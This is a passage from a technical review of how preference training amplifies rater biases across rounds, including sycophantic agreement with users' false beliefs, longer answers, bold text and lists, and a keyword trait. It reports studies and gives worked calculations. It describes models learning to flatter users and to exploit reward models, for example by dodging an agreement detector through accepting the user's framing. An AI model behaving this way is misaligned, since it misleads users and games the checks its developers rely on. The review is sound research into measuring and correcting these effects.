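| 10 | 57.7 | 93.5% | 65.0% |

The raters' preference is the same in every row. At β = 10, a preference shared by six in ten raters produces a model that agrees more than nine times in ten.

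The random flips weaken the effect of rater bias but don't create a bias themselves. If raters had no preference, flipping a quarter of the labels would leave the split at 50%, the gap at zero and agreement at 20%. Noise offers less protection than the table might suggest, because flipped labels shrink the useful differences in score as well as the harmful one, and a developer who sees little improvement in the model may increase β. With the noisy labels, β = 10 raises agreement almost to the level that β = 5 reaches with clean ones.

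The 60% in the example is close to the 59% for human raters in HH-RLHF, but the 59% covers true claims as well as false ones. For invalid moral or personal claims, agreement led by only 3.4 points, which means raters chose it in about 53% of mixed pairs if ties were as common as in the whole dataset. If 53% replaces 60% in the example, agreement rises to 31% at β = 5 and 45% at β = 10, so a three-point leaning can still more than double the rate if optimisation is strong enough.

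The size of the shift also depends on the starting rate of agreement. Shapira and colleagues note that p · (1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost never gives way to the user, which they say effectively eliminates the effect. This holds for weak optimisation, but as optimisation gets stronger, a low starting rate delays the shift, and only a rate of zero prevents it. With the 60% preference, a model that starts at 1% agreement reaches 7% at β = 5 and 37% at β = 10.

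This arithmetic applies to any preference, whether or not it is a bias. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that standard RLHF can exaggerate a majority preference even with a perfect reward model. Without a KL penalty, if 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, the policy that maximizes the reward gives the majority's answer every time. With the penalty, a policy that starts with two answers at 50% each reproduces a 60% preference exactly at β = 1 but gives the popular answer 88% of the time at β = 5. An increase in a trait after training is therefore weak evidence that raters were wrong to favour it.

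Xiao and colleagues try to preserve minority preferences by replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the policy matches the proportions in the reward model. In their experiments on two small language models, the mismatch fell by 29% and 41%. Matching these proportions is an attractive target for questions of taste, such as coffee or tea, but a poor one for false beliefs. If the only choices were one answer that agrees with the false belief and one that corrects it, a policy that matched the raters in the example would agree 60% of the time, compared with 27% under ordinary training at β = 1.

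Best-of-N selection, in which developers keep the highest-scoring of N answers, follows a similar equation, but only the ranking of the answers matters. In the example, every agreeing answer outranks every correcting one, so selection returns an agreeing answer whenever the N draws include one. The probability of this is 1 − 0.8ᴺ, which is 67% for N = 5 and 89% for N = 10. The result would be the same if raters preferred agreement by only 51% to 49%. Real scores overlap between the two groups, which weakens the effect, but a small rater bias can still have a large effect on which answers are selected.

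### Why a majority is not enough

If agreeing answers differ in score, a majority preference for agreement no longer guarantees a positive mean gap. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a case in which raters nearly always prefer agreement but the mean gap is negative. This can happen because the gap averages log-odds rather than wins. An answer that wins 60% of its comparisons has log-odds of 0.41, while one that wins 1% has log-odds of −4.6.

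Suppose, again with invented figures, that nine in ten of the agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other tenth flatter the user so clumsily that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of mixed pairs. But the mean gap in log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so very weak optimisation will reduce agreement slightly.

Stronger optimisation removes this protection. At β = 1, agreement rises from 20% to 25%, and at β = 5 it reaches 63%, almost as high as it would be without the clumsy answers. Training eliminates those answers first, and their low scores then no longer limit the growth of the more skilful agreement that remains. The researchers' construction has the same structure, so it too would show amplification instead of a negative gap at a large enough β.

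A few excellent corrections would protect the model better. Suppose that all agreeing answers have the same score, and that they win 60% of comparisons with nine-tenths of the corrections but only 1% of comparisons with the excellent remaining tenth. Agreeing answers again win 54% of mixed pairs, with a mean gap of −0.09. At β = 1, however, agreement now falls to about 2%, because training makes the excellent corrections common. A developer who knew only the size of the raters' majority and the mean gap could not distinguish these two cases. She would also need to know how the scores vary within each group, especially which kind of answer scores highest.

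### Several rounds

Suppose that the developers in the original example repeat the round at β = 1, and that raters keep choosing agreement in 60% of mixed pairs. If the KL penalty in each round measures distance from the previous round's policy, each round multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. Agreement rises from 20% to 27%, 36% and then 46% over the first three rounds. After five rounds it reaches 65.5%, the same as after a single round at β = 5. If each round instead restarts from the original model, measures distance from that model and has the same gap, agreement ends at 27% every time.

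The starting weights make no difference in this idealized setting. A policy trained from the latest weights, but penalized for distance from the original model, would also end each round at 27%. Real training usually stops before reaching the exact optimum, so the starting weights can matter too.

In this calculation, each round builds on the last, as compounding requires, but only through the moving penalty. Raters in the second round compare answers from a more agreeable policy, but their preference is unchanged, so the second reward model has the same gap as the first. Developers who reused the first reward model and collected no new labels would see the same rise to 27%, 36% and 46%. The fifth step of the proposed loop, in which raters respond to a shifted baseline, has no effect unless their preference changes too.

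A change in raters' preferences between rounds could greatly affect the result. If their preference for agreement grew from 60% to 65% and then 70% as they got used to agreeable answers, the three rounds would end at 27%, 41% and 62%. If they grew tired of agreement and their preference fell from 60% to 50% and then 40%, the rounds would end at 27%, 27% and 20%, with the third reversing the increase from the first. Nothing in the derivation makes either case more likely.

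### Tests with public reward models

Shapira and colleagues checked how often existing reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. They took factual questions from datasets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and added pressure from the user. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer but said she wasn't sure of it. In others, she doubted the model's reply and asked "Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers instructed a language model to write 64 answers that supported the user's view and 64 that put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

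Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier reply. It was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

The reward models favoured the false answer on 30% to 40% of prompts, so they favoured correction on most. A reward model that could not tell true answers from false ones, and had no preference for agreement, would favour the false answer about half the time. Some of the 30% to 40% may therefore reflect failure to identify the right answer rather than a learned preference for agreeing with users. Researchers could separate the two by scoring the same false answer with and without the user's hint, since the hint should change the score only if the model prefers agreement.

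The two instructions may also have produced answers in different styles. The researchers acknowledge that the reward models may have scored the agreeing answers higher for their encouraging tone, and that they did not control for length or strength of sentiment. In one of their prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer, so agreeing is correct. If those prompts were counted, part of the measured tilt toward agreement was justified.

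In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether the gap predicts the effect of selecting answers by reward-model score. They divided the prompts by the sign of the mean gap, drew N answers to each from another model, which had been trained to follow instructions but not yet with RLHF, and kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. As N grew, agreement with the user became more common on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less common on the others.

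The mathematics nearly guarantees this outcome, because the same reward model measured the gap and chose the answers. The experiment does show that a gap between answers written to instructions carries over to answers that another model gives without those instructions. It does not connect the gap to rater bias, because the researchers did not examine the labels behind the reward models. They also report that an RLHF-trained version of the second model was more sycophantic than the version without RLHF. That comparison agrees with the theory, but it used a ready-made model, so the measured gaps may not explain the difference.

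Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using scores from an AI judge in place of human raters. They selected 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement. For each value, they wrote one scoring guide that emphasized it and another that suppressed it. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with the emphasizing guides showed inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained with the suppressing guides. Values picked at random moved the rate in both directions. The effect is modest, given that the researchers selected the values for their tendency to produce it. Still, the experiment shows that a leaning in the scores can pass to a model through training, without selection among finished answers.

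### Where real training departs from the derivation

The derivation assumes unlimited labels, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. It also assumes that raters' choices fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer a single score. Raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A violate that assumption. Shapira and colleagues construct a set of inconsistent preferences for which the mixed-pair statistic is 0.32 in favour of agreement, but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of 0.07 against agreement.

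They also prove that the statistic still gives the right sign if the reward model's errors are small enough. Let ε be the average difference between the model's predicted probabilities and the raters' actual ones on mixed pairs, and suppose all these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. The gap is then at least the statistic minus ε / [δ(1 − δ)]. For biases of realistic size, this allows only small errors. With probabilities between 10% and 90% and an average error of 3 percentage points, the subtracted term is 0.33, which removes most of the 0.41 in the worked example. At 4 points the term is 0.44, so a positive gap is no longer guaranteed, although there may well still be one.

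A more serious difficulty is that the derivation treats each prompt separately, whereas in a real network, training on one prompt also changes the answers to others. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that sycophancy rose after training on data that contained no visible examples of it. They studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The researchers took 1,000 factual questions that the model answered correctly, had a simulated user object in one of 11 ways, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. The rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after it.

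In almost half of the roughly 260,000 pairs, the developers marked the answer of a large model, Qwen3-32B, as the winner and that of a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, as the loser, without anyone judging the answers. In nearly all the rest, GPT-4.1 chose the winner. Only 11 pairs in the dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and in those both answers did as the user asked. However, when the researchers tested the two Qwen models directly, the larger one gave way to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on the unjudged pairs alone produced a model that gave way 35% of the time. Training on the same pairs with the winners and losers swapped produced a rate of 0.6%.

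Blank and colleagues explain the transfer by working out which scores would best account for such labels. If every winner comes from one model and every loser from another, the best score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio between the winning model's probability of writing it and the losing model's. A policy that learns these scores moves towards whatever distinguishes the winning model, apparently including behaviour that no pair displays. Across 15 combinations of winning and losing models, the logarithm of the ratio between their sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. The researchers also argue that the policy did not simply learn a general preference for agreement from the pairs.

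In the idealized theory, therefore, only mixed pairs create a gap, but preference training can also make a model sycophantic in other ways. A developer who found no mixed pairs in the data could not conclude that training was safe, and a rise in sycophancy is not enough to show that raters caused it. DPO also does not always increase sycophancy. On Tülu-3-8B, where GPT had picked the winning answers from a pool of many models, sycophancy fell slightly after DPO. It more than doubled when the researchers regenerated the answers with the large and small Qwen models.

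### Subtracting the gap from the reward

If the gap in scores causes the rise, developers could cancel it before training the policy. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀)

with no penalty when this comes out negative. In the worked example, λ is 0.41 at every β and agreement stays at 20%. The researchers prove that, among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, this correction gives the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, with closeness measured by KL divergence. The penalty leaves the ranking within each group alone, so training can still favour a clear correction over a muddled one. It also leaves the starting model's own 20% in place.

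To apply the formula, developers must know which prompts contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. Finding a separate λ for each prompt would take a lot of work, so the researchers also propose a single value that keeps agreement from rising on average, though it may still rise on some prompts. Any method of detecting agreement will make mistakes, and a policy trained against it may learn to exploit them. For example, it might accept the user's framing without stating that she is right.

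The closest test of the theory, Papadatos and Freedman's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), predates it. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognize sycophancy from a reward model's internal activity and subtracted the classifier's output from the reward. They then asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, with the user saying that she liked the poem, disliked it, or giving no opinion. GPT-4 judged how much her opinion changed the tone of the feedback. As the researchers selected the highest-scoring answer from larger sets, up to 32 answers, sycophancy rose under the ordinary reward and fell under the corrected one.

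Papadatos and Freedman set the size of their penalty by comparing how much the two scores varied, not by using the formula for λ. They did not train a policy, and they left the trade-off with performance to later work. The minimal correction from Shapira and colleagues is meant to improve that trade-off, but they say they haven't measured it either, and the correction has not been tested in a full training run.

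It may also be the wrong tool when the data contain no visible agreement to penalize. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the data or the loss failed to control the kind of transfer that Blank and colleagues had found. The researchers had more success when they located a direction in the network's activity that corresponds to sycophancy and penalized the model during DPO whenever its preference between two answers depended on that direction. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, this reduced sycophancy with the same preference data and preserved general capabilities.

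## Answer length and formatting over repeated rounds

Length is the easiest cue to track from one round to the next because a program can count words, whereas deciding whether an answer endorses a false belief takes judgement. However, the studies that tracked length over several rounds all got their labels from AI judges, and the evidence about human raters comes from single rounds.

### What one round does to length

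By 2023, developers knew that RLHF tended to make answers longer, and they mostly treated this as a side effect of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the gain in reward came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama, small and dated by current standards, on three sets of preference labels. In the first set, human raters had labelled answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI system for answering open questions. The second set contained answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counted as the winner. In the third set, RLCD, a language model had written the winners and losers under different instructions, such as one to be unhelpful, and nobody compared the results.

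The researchers grouped answers by length into brackets 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one). If training improves more than length, answers written after training should score higher than answers written before it in the same bracket.

| Source of labels | Average tokens before training | After training | Share of reward gain found within brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human raters) | 100 | 230 | 2% |
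| Stack Exchange (upvotes) | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD (instructions to a model) | 59 | 94 | 27% |

The 2% figure is somewhat uncertain because WebGPT answers grew so much that few length brackets contained both old and new ones. When a stronger KL penalty held the answers to about 120 tokens, the share was 15%. The Stack Exchange figure may be higher because the starting model's answers were already close to the maximum length.

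WebGPT's human raters favoured length only slightly, choosing the longer answer in 55.7% of comparisons. Yet among answers to the same question, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The labels seem to have contained little else for it to learn. It predicted 61.5% of the raters' choices, not much better than always picking the longer answer. When Singhal and colleagues discarded comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than chance. The same balancing worked well on Stack Exchange, where the trained policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model (148 tokens) and won 57% of comparisons with the policy trained on the full data.

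Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded an answer only for approaching a target length. Judged by a panel of prompted OpenAI models, the resulting policies beat the starting model about as often as policies trained on learned rewards did: 56% against 58% for WebGPT, 59% against 58% for Stack Exchange, and 64% against 63% for RLCD. A bias toward long answers in the panel would not by itself explain the WebGPT result. The length-only policy averaged 118 tokens, but when the researchers kept the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the average was 141 tokens and the win rate only 48%. Training for length must have changed something else as well. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so that answers grew by becoming more descriptive. Without the penalty, the WebGPT answers were longer still but won only 53%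 of the time.

Training can also make a model's answers longer, on average, than both the preferred and the rejected answers in its training data. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports this result for a model trained with DPO on HH-RLHF, a dataset labeled by human raters.

### Length from round to round

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, first trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on examples that people had written and ranked, then ran two rounds of DPO without human labels. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each prompt and graded them itself on a five-point scale, and the best and worst answers became a training pair. Its average answer grew from 1,092 characters before these rounds to 1,552 after the first and 2,552 after the second.

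Yuan and colleagues measured quality on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 requests on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%, though they acknowledge that answer length may have contributed. They also judged answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each one, and the later models again did better. This makes it less likely that the gains reflect a quirk of GPT-4, but people may also prefer longer answers.

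Answer length grew by 42% in the first round and 64% in the second. The larger increase may reflect compounding bias, but it may also reflect extra training, since the second round used 6,942 pairs and the first used 3,964.

Later studies usually add a win rate that controls for length, following *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). The method, which *RainbowPO* (2024) describes, fits a statistical model to the judge's choices. In simplified form it is

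log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b · d + c

where P is the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer, a is the tested model's general advantage, d is the difference in length between the two answers, b is the effect of that difference on the judge, and c is the effect of the particular request. Setting d to zero gives an estimate of how often the tested model would win if the answers were equally long. According to *RainbowPO*, this correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98. Arena voters lean towards long answers themselves, though, so agreement with them doesn't prove that the corrected figure is free of the bias.

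Two studies report both win rates over several rounds. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports rerunning the self-grading procedure for four rounds on a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. To discourage length, this version took the shortest of the answers scoring near the top as the winner and the longest of those scoring near the bottom as the loser. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, ran three rounds on another small model. They used the same rater throughout, a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings. One run had a length penalty from the second round on, and another had none.

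| Training run (AI labels in every case) | Average length in characters | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-grading, no length rule | 1,092 → 1,552 → 2,552 | 9.9% → 15.4% → 20.4% | Not reported |
| Self-grading, with length rule | 1,943 → 1,983 → 1,940 → 1,967 → 2,005 | 25.1% → 27.1% → 29.8% → 34.6% → 35.4% | 25.5% → 26.9% → 30.4% → 34.9% → 35.5% |
| Fixed reward model, no penalty | 1,376 at the start, about 5,600 after three rounds | 12.4% at the start, 57.6% after three rounds | 17.7% at the start, 45.5% after three rounds |
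| Fixed reward model, penalty from round 2 | 1,376 → 2,058 → 1,938 → 2,045 | 12.4% → 30.5% → 41.7% → 50.3% | 17.7% → 29.4% → 42.1% → 50.5% |

In both runs without a length control, answers were longest in the final round, so it is unclear where the growth would have stopped. Length can keep rising for longer than the share of answers with a yes-or-no trait, because that share cannot exceed 100%, while length is limited only by the maximum output that the developers allow. With a length control, answers stayed close to 2,000 characters while both win rates continued to rise, so the gains over rounds did not depend on answers getting longer.

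Liu and colleagues found meaningless repetition and needlessly complicated reasoning in the 5,600-character answers. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder requests, the unpenalised model scored 18.1%, while a model trained with one round of DPO scored 22.1%. Their text gives the unpenalised model's length-controlled win rate as 12%, but that is apparently the gap in points between its two win rates. Their table gives 45.5%, and even that is uncertain. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the length correction needs both long and short answers from each model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for them. If a model almost never writes short answers, the correction has to extrapolate how well they would do.

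The reward model never changed, so this growth did not require a change in the rater's standard. Liu and colleagues measured each round's KL penalty relative to the latest policy, as in the earlier multi-round calculation. Fresh answers mattered for performance, since training longer on the first round's pairs brought no significant gain.

### What the controls changed

Liu and colleagues put their penalty inside the DPO objective. For each pair, training tries to make the following quantity large:

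log σ(m + α · (L_w − L_l))

L_w and L_l are the token lengths of the winner and the loser, and σ is the function in the Bradley–Terry formula that turns a difference in scores into a probability. The margin m measures how far training has raised the winner's probability relative to the loser's, and it is zero at the start of a round. The researchers set α to 0.02. If the winner is 50 tokens longer, the length term adds 1, and σ starts at 73% instead of 50%. The pair then has less influence on the policy, because length already seems to explain part of its label. If the winner is 50 tokens shorter, σ starts at 27% and the pair has more influence.

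The rule in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* applies to the labels instead, and its strength determines whether answers get longer or shorter. After three rounds, the self-graded answers averaged 1,967 characters. A fourth round without the rule raised the average to 2,063, while one with a strict version lowered it to 1,806. The round without the rule had a higher ordinary win rate than the strict one (36.1% against 32.0%) but a lower length-controlled rate (34.7% against 35.8%), so a developer using only the ordinary rate would have chosen the longer answers.

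Removing the rule for that round lengthened answers by 5%, compared with 64% in Yuan and colleagues' last round. The two experiments used different models, and the smaller model already wrote answers about as long as GPT-4 Turbo's when its training began. How fast answers lengthen evidently depends on more than whether length is controlled.

The gains from further rounds also do not always last. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports that length-controlled win rates fell in the third round, both for its own method and for training with an AI judge. It suggests that they fell because every round reused the same prompts.

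*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also reports a case where the rater's own bias grew. In a variant of the procedure, the model compared pairs of its own judgements and trained on the ones it preferred, to improve its judging. At first it favoured the judgement that gave the higher score in 63% of comparisons, but after one round of this training it did so in 98%. Over two rounds, the average score it gave to a fixed model's answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds and say that its biases hindered further improvement. Human raters don't learn from their own verdicts this directly, so the result is weak evidence about them, but a developer who lets a model train itself as a judge has reason to expect a similar drift towards higher scores.

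### Bold text and lists

Raters can also take in formatting at a glance. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) measured how often it appeared in answers that people or GPT-4 had compared. In human votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of winning answers and 4.5% of losing ones contained bold text, while 38.8% and 31.7% contained lists. The gaps were wider in GPT-4's choices on AlpacaEval, where 42.8% of winners and 16.8% of losers contained bold text, and 61.7% and 50.0% contained lists. The researchers conclude that people and GPT-4 both favour length, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an eager opening such as "Sure", that GPT-4's preferences are usually stronger, and that only GPT-4 favours emojis and links.

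These counts come from different requests and different models, and stronger models may use more bold text. Zhang and colleagues therefore took answers that used bold text, lists or emojis, removed that formatting without changing the content, and showed GPT-4 both versions. With ties counted as half a win, GPT-4 preferred the bold version 89.5% of the time, the emoji version 87% and the list version 76%. In a few cases, adding bold text made GPT-4 reverse its ranking of two answers. The researchers did not run the format-removal test on people, so it does not measure human bias.

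Public reward models showed similar preferences, though not for every format. One of them, ArmoRM, scored the bold version higher 98% of the time but showed no preference for or against lists.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately added a formatting bias to preference data to trace it from labels to policy. They first removed every answer with bold text or lists from a dataset labelled by GPT-4 and trained a reward model on the rest. This model scored the bold version of an answer higher in 57.5% of test pairs and the list version higher in 51%. They then added pairs in which an answer with the format always beat the same answer without it. When bold pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the preference for bold text rose to 88%. In a separate test, the same share of list pairs raised the preference for lists to 77.5%.

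At most about 500 pairs had this effect, but the researchers had first deleted every other example of the format. The planted pairs were therefore the only ones in which just one answer used the format, and that answer always won. Five hundred pairs would have had much less influence among thousands of ordinary comparisons in which bold answers sometimes lost. The experiment shows that a format's share of the dataset is a poor guide to its influence on a reward model.

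A reward model with both biases planted in it then selected the highest-scoring of N answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As N rose from 1 to 256, the share of selected answers with bold text went from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. These increases were much smaller than in the idealized calculation for agreement, where selecting among only ten answers made the favoured trait nearly universal. The effect was presumably weaker here because differences in content also affected the scores.

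Repeated training had a larger effect. The researchers started with a version of Llama 3 that had not had preference training and rarely used bold text, and trained it against the same reward model in several ways. One run used a single round of DPO on 60,000 prompts, with answers from the starting model. Another split those prompts into three rounds of 20,000, each with new answers from the latest policy. A third used PPO, the algorithm in Singhal's study, which generates new answers throughout training.

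| Training | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| One round of DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Three rounds of DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

This comes close to the control run needed to test for compounding, because the single-round and three-round versions used the same prompts and the same number of labels. Three rounds produced more than six times as much bold text as one round. The three-round policy was already about as biased after its first 20,000 prompts as the single-round policy was after 60,000, so the extra growth came in the later rounds.

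A rough calculation suggests one reason bold text could become more common over repeated rounds. Zhang and colleagues drew five answers to each prompt and trained on the best and worst. If 0.4% of answers contain bold text and the draws are independent, only about 2% of prompts yield at least one answer with bold text. At 4%, about 19% do, so the second round has many more chances to reward it. The three-round run also measured its KL penalty from the latest policy, which let it move further, and the experiment doesn't show how much each effect contributed. Because the reward model was fixed, the experiment also doesn't show what would happen if raters labelled the new answers in each round.

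Frequent bold text also appeared without a planted bias. Zhang and colleagues tested an existing model that other researchers had trained from the same starting point by iterative DPO, using a reward model fitted to a larger body of ordinary preference data. The trained model used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than any of the deliberately biased runs.

### When the longer answer is the better one

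Much of this change may be an improvement. Five countries are easier to read in a list than in a sentence, and a fuller explanation can help someone who didn't understand a short one. In the three-round run, the length-controlled win rate more than tripled while bold text and lists became more common. However, GPT-4 judged the answers and favours both formats, and the length control doesn't correct for formatting.

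Removing the preference for length can also do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a 2025 experiment in which two methods for doing this lowered reward models' overall accuracy and more than doubled their failures on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

Studies therefore need to separate a preference for length from a preference for the extra content. Zhang's method of stripping the format works well for bold text, but cutting an answer in half also removes some of its content. *AudioJudge* (2025) instead examined pairs of spoken answers rated equally good, and found that every AI judge it tested tended to choose the longer one. These pairs made up only about a fifth of its data, and the bias hardly changed the judges' overall ranking of the models.

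*BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models on Chatbot Arena pairs in which style and human preference conflict. In each pair, one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much formatting, but people preferred the shorter one. A reward model that picks the longer answer goes against the human choice. The test can't detect the opposite mistake of marking down a long answer that people liked, so a reward model that always picked the shorter answer would get a perfect score.

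That mistake now seems common, at least in mathematics. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how often reward models scored a correct solution to a school maths problem above an incorrect one. A language model had rewritten some solutions to be at least two or three times as long without changing the answer.

| Reward model | Accuracy when the correct solution is concise | Accuracy when it is verbose |
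|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The older model, DeBERTa, did much better when the correct solution was verbose, and the newer ones did worse. Padding might deserve a lower score for style, but it shouldn't cause a correct solution to score below a wrong one. After a correction meant to cancel the effect of length, AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on verbose solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%. DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which suggests that nearly all of its apparent skill came from a preference for length.

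More exact criteria would not necessarily remove the pressure towards longer answers either. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study of training with detailed scoring guides, in which 90.2% of the weight went to items that gave credit for including something. Each item may have been reasonable, but the guides as a whole rewarded adding material far more than leaving it out. Longer answers satisfied more of these items, and answers grew longer during training there too.

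## A keyword bias followed through five rounds

In Zhang's three-round experiment with bold text, the reward model stayed fixed, so nobody judged the new policy's answers. Hahm and colleagues collected new labels and trained a new reward model in each of five rounds. They tracked only whether an answer contained the word "AI".

The researchers started from a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5 whose better answers tended to contain "AI", whatever the request was about, and whose worse answers tended not to. For the first round, they took 5,120 prompts from HH-RLHF and sampled four answers to each. The rater, an AI judge (GPT-4.1), ranked the answers by helpfulness, harmlessness and similar qualities. The highest-ranked and lowest-ranked answers to each prompt became a training pair.

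### A word that the judge did not favour

Before training, the share of answers containing the word was 0.194. After one round it was about 1.0, whether the researchers trained the policy with PPO or DPO. Quality rose at the same time, as judged by GPT-4.1, which increasingly preferred the new answers to the starting model's.

When the researchers showed GPT-4.1 pairs of answers with similar content, one with the word "AI" and one without, it chose the answer without the word in 79.4% of cases. In the training pairs, however, it was choosing between good and poor answers, and the good ones usually contained the word.

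The researchers also ran a survey to check whether people would choose the same way. Twenty crowdworkers each read four answers to each of 50 prompts and picked the best and worst, using written criteria much like the judge's. The researchers did not train any model on these choices.

| Which answer contains "AI" | AI judge's training pairs | Human survey |
|---|---|---|
| Only the preferred one | 41.21% | 36.05% |
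| Only the rejected one | 0.12% | 1.31% |
| Both | 3.12% | 4.23% |
| Neither | 55.55% | 58.41% |

When only one answer in a pair contained the word, the AI judge chose that answer 99.7% of the time and people chose it 96.5% of the time. Both rates are far above the 59% for agreement with the user in HH-RLHF. Part of the difference comes from pairing the best answer with the worst, which leaves out close calls.

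The first reward model learned some preference for the word. In 1,000 new pairs with similar content, it scored the version with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time, by an average of 0.61 points. Among the starting model's own answers, those with "AI" led by an average of 8.48 points. The two sets of answers differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the reward model was mostly responding to the quality that accompanied the word.

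Replacing the reward model did not solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four public reward models, all of which usually scored the version without "AI" higher when the content was similar. The researchers used each of them to select the best of N answers from the starting model, and "AI" still became more common as N grew. The starting model's good answers contained the word, so selecting good answers also selected for the word.

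This case therefore skips the first two steps of the proposed loop. The criterion was fairly explicit and the rater did not rely on a superficial cue, yet one round of training amplified the trait. Agreement with users could spread in the same way if most users are right.

The researchers also optimised hard, using a KL penalty weight of 0.001 in their PPO runs, which corresponds to an optimisation strength of β = 1,000. In the idealised derivation, a lead of 0.01 points for answers with the word would multiply their odds by about 22,000 at that strength, so it is not surprising that nearly every answer ended up with the word.

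### Removing or weakening the link

If the link between quality and the word caused the growth, the growth should disappear without that link. Hahm and colleagues built two more starting models, one with a weak link and one with almost none. For each, they trained a reward model on that starting model's own labelled pairs and used it to select answers.

With the weak link, the share of selected answers containing "AI" rose from 11.0% with one draw to 33.2% with the best of 16. The original model's share rose from about 20% to 60% in the same test. For the model with almost no link, the share did not rise. The word appeared in only the rejected answer in 9.21% of that model's training pairs and in only the preferred answer in 5.74%, which fits the judge's slight tendency to prefer answers without it.

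Another control tested whether the labels could make an ordinary model use "AI" more often. The researchers used two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, in which good answers were no more likely than poor ones to contain the word. They trained reward models on the original biased pairs, then used those to train the two models with PPO. By the time answer quality peaked in training, the share of answers containing "AI" had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama. If this test used the same 500 prompts as the main evaluation, the Llama increase is about twenty answers, so chance could explain much of it.

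These increases are much smaller than the rise to nearly 100%, which suggests that most of the original growth depended on the link in the policy's own answers. They also show that a model can pick up a trait from labels on another model's answers, even if its own answers show no such link. This is a risk for developers who reuse preference data.

The researchers then mixed pairs in which only the preferred answer contained "AI" into ordinary HH-RLHF data, at shares of 0%, 3% and 5%. Amplification appeared at 5% and was about as strong as with the original dataset. In Zhang's experiment with formatting, 0.7% was enough, but Zhang's team had first deleted all other examples of the format.

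### What happened in later rounds

After each round, Hahm and colleagues took the best-performing policy and drew four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked these answers, and the researchers added the resulting pairs to all the earlier ones. They trained a new reward model on the combined data and restarted the policy from the initial model, which used the word in about a fifth of its answers. Only the ranked pairs carried over from one round to the next.

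In rounds 2 and 3, the word spread much as it had in round 1. It spread more slowly in round 4, and in round 5 the growth was largely suppressed. But answer quality also improved more slowly in round 5.

Each of the first three rounds amplified the trait, but the increases did not compound because each restart undid the previous one. The experiment also left little room for compounding, since nearly all answers already contained the word at the end of round 1. It can still test whether fresh labels correct the bias. The table below shows how the training data changed. The pair counts are calculated from the published percentages and the size of each new batch.

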